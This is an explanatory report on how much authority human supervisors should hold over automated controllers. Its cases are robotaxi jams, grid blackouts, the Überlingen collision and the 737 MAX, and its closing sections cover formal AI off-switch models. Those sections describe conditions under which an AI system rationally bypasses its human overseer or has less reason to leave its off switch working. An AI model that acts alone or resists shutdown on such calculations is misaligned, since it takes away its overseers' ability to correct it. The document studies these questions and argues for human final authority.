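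Regulators have begun to ask for some of the missing data. California's new rules require companies to report immobilised cars, depending on the type of permit, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). A federal bill that Markey introduced in January 2026 would require companies to report unplanned stoppages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the state can also limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. The state could use this power if a fleet outgrew its support staff, but it would need to know the staff's workload.

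### The jams of July and November 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the north of San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. But many people in the area also lost phone service, and a car with no connection can't get help even if an assistant is free.

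No public account confirms that a shortage of remote assistance caused the July jam. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. He also cited reports that manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If those reports are right, the people next to the cars couldn't make up for the missing remote help.

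The evidence for November is even weaker. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes a jam apparently caused by floodwater, and no published report links it to remote assistance. No published report links remote assistance to the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways that month, either. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes three cars that entered a closed construction zone and another that tried to get around police vehicles slowing the traffic. If those cars continued without requesting remote assistance, more agents would have made no difference.

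*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. Herger doesn't mention remote assistance, so it is unclear whether the cars requested help. If they all did, a system that handled each car independently would have received 23 requests about one van. An agent who could see that the requests were all about the same van might have needed to answer only once.

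## Can a person called in late understand and act in time?

A supervisor who can respond immediately may still act too late, because they first have to work out what state the system is in. Months of watching automation run smoothly are poor preparation for that.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement of the problem. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

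Taking over requires skill. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. The job is also harder than normal, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over.

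Knowledge of the plant fades too. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the work by hand, most of whom will have retired by now, and that later generations would lack this experience.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they mostly worked out predictions and decisions they would soon need. A person who has to act immediately after a call has none of these ready.

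Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Asking people to watch more carefully therefore won't work, and an alarm system has to do the monitoring instead. But somebody then has to notice if the alarm system fails.

Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose a vessel develops a leak that grows by 0.1 litres a minute every minute, and the level loop can add up to 3 litres a minute to compensate. The level stays constant for 30 minutes, until the inlet valve is fully open. The contents then fall by 5 litres in the next 10 minutes, which sets off the low-level alarm, and by 20 litres in 20 minutes, which is the maximum allowable loss. The operator has 10 minutes to respond to a fault that began 40 minutes before the alarm. An alarm set to go off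 when the valve had used half its spare capacity would have given the operator 35 minutes. Bainbridge recommends checking for unusual movements like this, as well as having alarms on the variable under control.

Bainbridge's paper draws on many smaller studies but doesn't measure how much any plant loses through automation. She also allows for exceptions, since operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training.

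### Experiments on people out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the expert system failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely occurred because people under automation took in information passively instead of working with it.

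An experiment like this is too short for skills to fade much, so the delay probably came from people's poor understanding of the situation. More training wouldn't necessarily remove the delay, but leaving people some of the decisions might.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing work between a person and a computer in a simulated control task. People gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it was working. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

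The best arrangement for ordinary days may therefore be a bad one for emergencies. If more automation saves 2 an hour but makes each failure cost 1,000 more, it is worthwhile only if failures are more than 500 hours apart on average. If rarer failures also leave people less practised, each failure costs even more, and the average interval must be longer still.

People can also rely too much on automation that is still running. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the computer monitored better. Both groups had access to the correct readings, so the difference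 came from how they used them.

### Time scales

How much this matters depends on how fast the system can fail. Most of the times below come from two official blackout reports: the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), and the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The 15 to 30 minutes given for the operator comes from Bainbridge.

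| Event | Time |
| --- | --- |
| A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line | can be under 0.1 seconds |
| A backup relay waits in case a closer relay acts first | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Spain, 2025: from the first large loss of generation to separation from France and Morocco | 24 seconds |
| North America, 2003: from the loss of the critical line to the end of the cascade | about 7 minutes |
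| An operator gets a feel for the process before taking over | 15 to 30 minutes |
| The usual procedure for relieving an overloaded line takes effect | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Ohio, 2003: from the loss of the first key line to the point of no return | 60 minutes |

Bainbridge thought people could shut a process down by hand if it could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable. Similarly, nuclear safety standards don't count on operators to act in the first minutes of an accident.

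By these standards, nobody could have stepped in during the last 24 seconds in Spain, but in Ohio there was time.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. Relays on each power line acted on local readings, FirstEnergy's control room supervised the company's grid, and a regional coordinator called MISO oversaw several utilities.

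FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. The control room's computers kept collecting correct readings and sending them to MISO and to a neighbouring utility, AEP, but FirstEnergy's operators received no more alarms. The system had no alarm for its own failure, so it did not alert them to the problem. The computer staff restarted a server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

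*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, notes that more than 90 minutes passed after the alarms stopped before the operators suspected anything. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that time. Suppose 40 alarms normally arrive every 90 minutes, independently of one another. Only about one alarm in 800 would then be followed by a gap of more than 15 minutes, so a timer that sounded after 15 minutes without an alarm would give a false warning less than once a day. On 14 August it would have sounded at about 14:29, more than half an hour before the first key line failed.

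That line failed at 15:05, a second at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. All three had touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each failure increased the load on the remaining lines.

The operators could no longer see the state of the whole system, but other people kept telling them about parts of it. AEP called at 14:32 to say that a shared line had briefly disconnected, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. From 15:35, a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes in three increasingly urgent calls. According to the Task Force, the operators relied on outdated information to dismiss correct reports from outside. They also rarely told each other what they heard. At 15:42, one of them told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".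 Around 15:45, the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

MISO, one level up, should have been able to warn them, but at about 12:15 that day the program it used to estimate the state of the grid had given a bad result. An analyst turned off the program's automatic five-minute schedule to fix it, forgot to turn the schedule back on and went to lunch. The program then failed again because it had the wrong status for a line in a neighbouring area. It was fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. MISO had also received signals that switches had opened on the first of FirstEnergy's three lines, but its software did not connect them to the loss of a line, and MISO did not learn of the loss until the evening.

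The remedy was to shed load, or deliberately cut off some customers. The Task Force's models indicate that cutting 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the critical line, Sammis-Star, in service. By just before 16:06, it would have taken 1,500 megawatts. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts. If the harm is proportional to the power lost, and if shedding load was certain to work, cutting 500 megawatts was worthwhile once the chance of the full blackout was above 500/61,800, or about 0.8 per cent. For 1,500 megawatts, the threshold was still only 2.4 per cent.

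However, people had less time than the hour from 15:05 to 16:05 suggests. The operators recognised a possible emergency about 40 minutes into it. They then had some 20 minutes to understand the situation and act, which is about as long as Bainbridge's operators needed just to understand what was happening. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and could cut off few customers by remote control, so even a quick decision might have taken a while to carry out.

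AEP had noticed an overload and at 15:35 asked its coordinator to prepare to cut power trades across the area. The third line failed while they were still discussing it, and the Task Force found that the cut would have had little effect anyway. AEP had a better view than FirstEnergy but had no control over the customers in Cleveland and Akron.

### How the relays spread the failure

At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line. Relays of this type detect short circuits by dividing a line's voltage by its current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. That afternoon the line was overloaded and its voltage was low, which produced the same low ratio without a short circuit. The relay followed its settings, but its local readings were not enough to distinguish an overload from a short circuit.

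In the next five minutes, relays with similar settings disconnected 13 more important lines. Each disconnection pushed power onto other lines, and their relays reacted to the overload. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The Task Force thinks each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something, if the relays had not acted so quickly. One line in Ohio had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load for 20 minutes. An extra 15 minutes to an hour might have been enough for people or automatic systems to shed load. Nobody can say how long the lines would have lasted, and FirstEnergy's operators had already missed an hour of warnings, but the relays removed any remaining chance to shed load in time.

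The relays needed to be fast because a real short circuit can damage equipment. Other fast automation helped contain the blackout. Most of New England kept its power after separating from the rest of the grid, because it had enough generation and because automatic systems quickly shed some load. The Task Force's models suggest that similar equipment in northern Ohio, set to shed load when the voltage fell, might have stopped the overloads from spreading. This equipment would have needed only a local voltage reading. NERC afterwards told grid companies to review the relay settings and its regional councils to study whether to install this kind of automatic load shedding.

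### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. Unlike in Ohio, the final failure took seconds.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce more of it than they use, which raises the voltage. The excess can be absorbed by generators or by shunt reactors, large coils that grid operators connect when the voltage is too high.

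EPRI, an American electricity research institute, describes a morning of repeated oscillations, with large, rapid voltage swings. Grid operators dealt with the oscillations successfully. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that one of the usual measures was to switch a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. But the measures also left Spanish lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine adds that operators had disconnected some reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations had pushed the voltage down.

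At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to choose and switch each of the others by hand, and they ran out of time:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe |
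| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

An operator who had noticed the first loss immediately would have had 19 seconds to understand it, pick a reactor and connect it before the next loss.

The generators disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage. They had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for those still running. There was almost no margin for this rise. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, the rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440.

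Automatic load shedding worked as planned in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also tends to lighten the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further when it is already too high.

### Generators that did not react to voltage

Most of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. If P is the output and Q the reactive power the plant absorbs, the rule is

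Q = kP

where k is a constant. The voltage does not appear in it. Suppose a solar plant absorbs 10 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts. If its owner cuts production to 60 because the price has fallen, the plant absorbs only 6, and the voltage rises. A plant that controlled voltage would instead absorb more whenever its own voltmeter showed too high a value. As with droop control, it would need no message from anybody.

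Each plant could measure the voltage at its own connection, which was the reading its local controller needed, but the control rule did not use it. EPRI (2025) says that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability. The grid operator planned to start using it in late 2025.

Conventional plants were supposed to control voltage, but some supplied less control than the rules required. The rules did not specify how fast the plants had to react and imposed no financial penalty. Bialek (2026) counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, where the disconnections began. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the expert panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating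 machines. The popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia therefore fits the evidence less well.

The Ohio operators had enough time but did not know what was happening. In Spain, even perfectly informed operators could not have done in the final seconds what an automatic voltage controller does continuously. They could contribute more with more time. The voltage had first varied significantly at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and Bialek says the rise was not unexpected. A person who can see the whole grid and has an hour to think is suited to deciding how many plants to keep ready for voltage control and how many reactors to leave connected.

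### What to automate after 2025

The expert panel recommends better voltage control by generators and defence plans that can cope with fast changes in voltage. It is more cautious about the reactors. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel asks for a detailed analysis of how to activate such equipment automatically and says that a common European approach should be considered "where appropriate". It does not order grid companies to automate the switching.

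There is good reason to analyse automatic reactor switching first, because the voltage fell as well as rose on the morning of the blackout. A program that reacted immediately might have connected and disconnected reactors with every swing, perhaps making the swings worse. One that waited a minute to confirm each change would have acted only after the collapse was over. Bialek notes that some of Spain's transformers already adjust voltage automatically, but with deliberate delays to avoid unnecessary operation. Continuous control by generators avoids part of this difficulty, because a generator can absorb slightly more or less reactive power, whereas a reactor must be switched fully on or off.

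Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. The company denies that its conduct caused the blackout and says it has adopted or is adopting many of the recommendations.

### Practice

People need practice to take over from automation. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. This would maintain their skill and give them a recent picture of the plant, though that picture would soon be out of date. These sessions would give them little experience of emergencies, since most shifts have none.

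Simulators can provide that experience. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. A simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies and problem-solving instead of specific responses. Written procedures also cover only the situations somebody has thought of, so operators who have learned only to follow them will be poorly prepared for the rest, which are the main reason for having a person there.

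FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. NERC later required at least five days of emergency training and drills a year for staff who run or monitor the main grid. The Task Force also wanted operators and computer staff to learn to recognise when automation was behaving abnormally. An instructor could train them for this by silently freezing the alarms during an otherwise ordinary exercise and timing how long the operators take to notice.

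Companies can also call people earlier. The Task Force recommended defining an "alert" state between normal operation and emergency, partly because nobody can stay highly attentive indefinitely. An operator called at the alert stage can spend 15 to 30 minutes learning the situation before having to act. Most of these calls will be unnecessary. If a call costs 100 and being prepared saves 10,000 in an emergency, early calls save more than they cost when more than one alert in 100 becomes an emergency.

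### Holding states

The controller can also give people time by putting the system into a state that will stay safe until they act. Bainbridge suggests automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a person or the automation has to stabilise it. When a failure develops a little too fast for careful thought, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. If there are more steps than a person can manage, the machine should do some of them.

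The Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin could have safely waited as long as necessary. That gave the remote agent time to look properly, but did not guarantee a correct answer. In San Francisco, stopping and waiting caused trouble because so many cars did it at once and some blocked ambulances.

Power grids have a similar problem. Disconnection is the safe state for a single line or generator, but the grid loses what that equipment was contributing. In both blackouts, equipment protected itself in ways that made conditions worse for the equipment still connected. Engineers therefore have to check that a holding state is safe when many controllers enter it at once, as well as when one does.

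A whole grid's closest equivalent to a holding state is to split into regions that can each balance their own supply and demand. Most of New England did this in 2003, but Spain and Portugal did not in 2025. Operators had to restore both countries' grids from a total blackout, which took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

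## Who should prevail when supervisor and local controller disagree?

A person and an automatic system sometimes give opposite instructions at the same moment. If there is no time to work out which is right, everyone involved must know in advance which to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft crews over southern Germany had about half a minute to respond to such a conflict, and the rules they had learned did not settle which instruction took priority.

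### The Überlingen collision

A Boeing 757 cargo plane was flying north near Lake Constance, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west. Both were at about 36,000 feet, and the same controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a device that exchanges signals with the devices in nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

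| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; within about two seconds, both crews begin to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
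| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out twice that TCAS was commanding a climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction had not come seven seconds before the TCAS command.

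The controller had radar and flight information for the whole sector but could not see what instructions TCAS had given either crew. TCAS had information only about nearby aircraft and none about the controller's instruction, but its information was more recent. The controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing descending until 21:35:12, about 14 seconds after the descent began.

The controller's wider view was also impaired that night. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have appeared on the screen about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich by phone.

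Either instruction would have prevented the collision on its own. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS directed it to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, and the BFU concluded that this instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because the Boeing followed TCAS and the Tupolev followed the controller, so both descended.

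### Why the onboard instruction now prevails

The rules at the time were contradictory. Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, let pilots use their own judgment. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. The BFU later added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority over controllers.

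The rule that TCAS prevails over the controller makes sense even if TCAS is no better a judge, because two crews that both follow TCAS move apart without anyone having to talk. If the rule had been to follow the controller whenever the two conflicted, the Tupolev crew would have obeyed the controller and descended. The Boeing crew had received no instruction from the controller, so they would have had no conflict to resolve and would have followed TCAS, which also told them to descend. To avoid this, crews would have to ignore TCAS whenever a controller might be talking to the other aircraft, which would make TCAS useless in many of the emergencies it exists for.

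The controller still has authority earlier on. If the controller had given an instruction by 21:33:49, a minute before the actual one, the aircraft would have stayed the required distance apart and TCAS would not have issued any instructions. Authority therefore passes from the controller, who has the wider view, to the local device as the time left to act shrinks, much as it does in a power grid.

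This handover works only if the controller learns of it. Under ICAO's existing procedures, controllers were not supposed to try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a TCAS instruction. But the Boeing crew reported its instruction 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report. The BFU asked ICAO to develop an automatic link that would send TCAS instructions to controllers.

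TCAS also had little ability to make up for a crew that disobeyed. It could reverse its instructions only if the aircraft met certain conditions, including already being more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and two aircraft descending together did not meet them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A general rule that local automation prevails would be dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Its flight software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports 189 deaths. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

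The FAA (2020) describes how MCAS repeatedly counteracted the pilots' corrections. They could correct the nose-down movement with a switch that adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the false reading continued, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each movement was the same size, regardless of where the stabiliser already was. As an invented example, if each command moved the stabiliser 10 units and the pilots undid 6 of them, it would be 20 units out of position after five rounds. In the accidents, the stabiliser ended up so far out of position that the crews could not compensate with the elevator, the movable surface that normally raises or lowers the nose.

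The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not use it. An alert meant to show pilots when the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

The pilots could overrule MCAS by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser. The crew of an earlier Lion Air flight did so after the same kind of failure, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019). They had not heard of MCAS, because Boeing had not told airlines about it, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them work out what to do. An override is a weak safeguard if the crew needs an extra pilot's help to find it.

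Boeing's changes put the pilots above MCAS and should also give them time to override it if it is wrong. The software now compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once for each high reading, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew respond.

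In both the TCAS and MCAS cases, the better rule was to follow the instruction based on more relevant information. TCAS had fresh data on the two aircraft and coordinated their movements. MCAS had one reading, while the pilots had several other instruments. Knowing which controller was human or which had the wider view would not have predicted which one should prevail.

### Formal and real authority

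The 737 MAX pilots had the right to overrule MCAS but little effective control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, unlike in team theory, a boss and a subordinate may prefer different projects.

A boss and a subordinate can both investigate the possible projects. If the boss finds out which is best, the boss chooses it. If not, the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because picking a project blindly would probably be worse. In that case, the boss has only formal authority, and the subordinate has the real authority.

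Let E be the chance that the boss is informed, e the chance that the subordinate is, and B the boss's gain from the best project. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, the boss gains a fraction α of B on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

- EB + (1 − E)eαB by keeping the right to decide
- eαB + (1 − e)EB by giving it to the subordinate

With B = 100, E = 0.5, e = 0.6 and α = 0.8, keeping the right is worth 74 and giving it away is worth 68. The difference comes from cases where both are informed and the boss would overrule the subordinate.

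However, a subordinate who can't be overruled has more reason to investigate. If delegation raised e from 0.6 to more than 0.8, the boss would do better to delegate. If α were only 0.5, no increase in e would be enough.

This argument about motivation applies to a plant manager or a field crew, but not to a level loop, which measures the level equally well whether or not an operator can overrule it. Another part of the theory does apply to machines. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority downwards, because the boss has no time to become informed. If overload cuts E from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example, the value to the boss of the right to decide falls from 6 to 1.2. Someone who has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day may have real authority over very few of them, despite having formal authority over them all.

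### Delegating or asking for a report

A supervisor who lacks information could also ask for a report and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegation and concluded that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent if the conflict between their aims is small compared with the principal's uncertainty.

In a standard example, head office has to set a plant's output between 0 and 100. Every value is equally likely to be the right one, and only the plant manager knows which it is. The manager always wants 10 units more than head office does. If the manager decides, the output is always 10 units too high, so the squared error is 100.

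If head office asks for the right figure and believes the answer, the manager will add 10. Head office knows this, so only a rough report is credible. The manager can say "below 30" or "above 30", and head office then chooses the middle of that range, 15 or 65. A manager whose true figure is exactly 30 would like 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, and so does not prefer either answer. The average squared error is about 308, three times as large as under delegation. With no report, head office would choose 50, and the average squared error would be about 833.

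In this example, delegation is better until the manager wants about 29 units too much. Reports stop being useful earlier, at 25 units, because head office can no longer believe even a rough report.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto proposes whatever will get approval, so the proposal reveals less of what the agent knows.

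This is an argument against routine human vetoes over automation, but it assumes that the supervisor knows how far the controller's aims differ from their own. A supervisor can tolerate or correct for a small, known bias, but a veto may be justified despite its drawbacks when nobody knows whether the controller's goal is slightly or badly wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a designer could build a machine that has good reason to let people overrule it. In the paper, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

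Suppose the robot's action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of doing 30 worth of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot should therefore wait and leave the off switch working, even though the action is probably good.

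The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as information about the action. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but the robot would learn nothing about the action from it, and so would have no reason to wait for a strike before acting.

The advantage of waiting also depends on the person choosing well. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction h of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 14h, which is better than acting as long as h is below about 43 per cent. But if the robot is 98 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.4h, so waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time.

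Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes how a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let that person switch it off.

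This makes overconfidence dangerous. A robot that is wrongly 98 per cent sure of its goal will bypass a fairly good supervisor when it most needs correcting.

### When both sides know something

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, but the Überlingen controller did not, and neither do most supervisors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information.

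In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is old code, written for version 1.0, or new code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

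| Operating system | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code has an average payoff of −1, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is +2. Always asking therefore has an overall average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

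The assistant can do better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, but a person with version 1.0 who didn't know which code it was would refuse it. The best policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the same goal as the assistant.

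Better communication can solve this. If the assistant could say which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make every decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed, or if the deciding side already knows everything relevant that the other knows.

Limited communication can have the opposite effect. They also prove that allowing the assistant one extra message can change the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. A milder case with invented payoffs shows how this happens. A controller has one of three readings, an operator knows which of three conditions the plant is in, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from making a certain adjustment:

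| Plant condition | Reading X | Reading Y | Reading Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +6 | −3 | +2 |
| 2 | −3 | +6 | +2 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

With no messages, the controller should always ask. The operator agrees in conditions 1 and 2, and the payoffs total 10 across the nine combinations.

If the controller now has a lamp that is always either red or green, it can use red for X and green for Y. The operator can then agree to a red request only in condition 1 and to a green request only in condition 2. No colour is left for reading Z, and if Z shared one with X or Y, the operator would refuse some good adjustments. The controller should therefore adjust without asking whenever it has reading Z. This gives a total of 15, compared with at most 14 if it always asks. With a third colour, the controller should go back to always asking, and the total is 16.

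Adding a short status message to keep the operator in charge could therefore give the controller a reason to bypass the operator more often. Giving the operator better information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the assistant should ask less often when the person knows the exact version number than when they know only its first digit.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Their model has a single decision and no penalty for asking. A real supervisor's time is limited, which would be a further reason not to ask.

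They also warn that the policy with the highest payoff may not be best for the person, because the payoffs may leave out things they care about. In the file example, always asking yields 0.75 less per task than the highest-payoff policy, under which the assistant acts alone in half the tasks. Suppose one in 1,000 of those solo actions caused a harm that the payoffs left out and the person would have prevented. Always asking would then be better if each such harm were worse for the person than losing 1,500 in payoff.

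### Current rules on final authority

Some recent rules give the last word to people. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output and can stop them safely. Article 14 does not require these people to be better judges than the system. The Act became law in 2024, with its duties for high-risk systems starting later.

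Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, similarly ranks human control above completing a task for the company's own models. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if the only way to finish is to get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

The best argument for such rules is that a controller may be unable to detect a mistake in its own goal or its only sensor. Every MCAS command would have appeared correct when checked against the sensor reading it had. If a machine could override a stop order whenever its calculations favoured continuing, the order would fail when those calculations were wrong, which is when people need it most.

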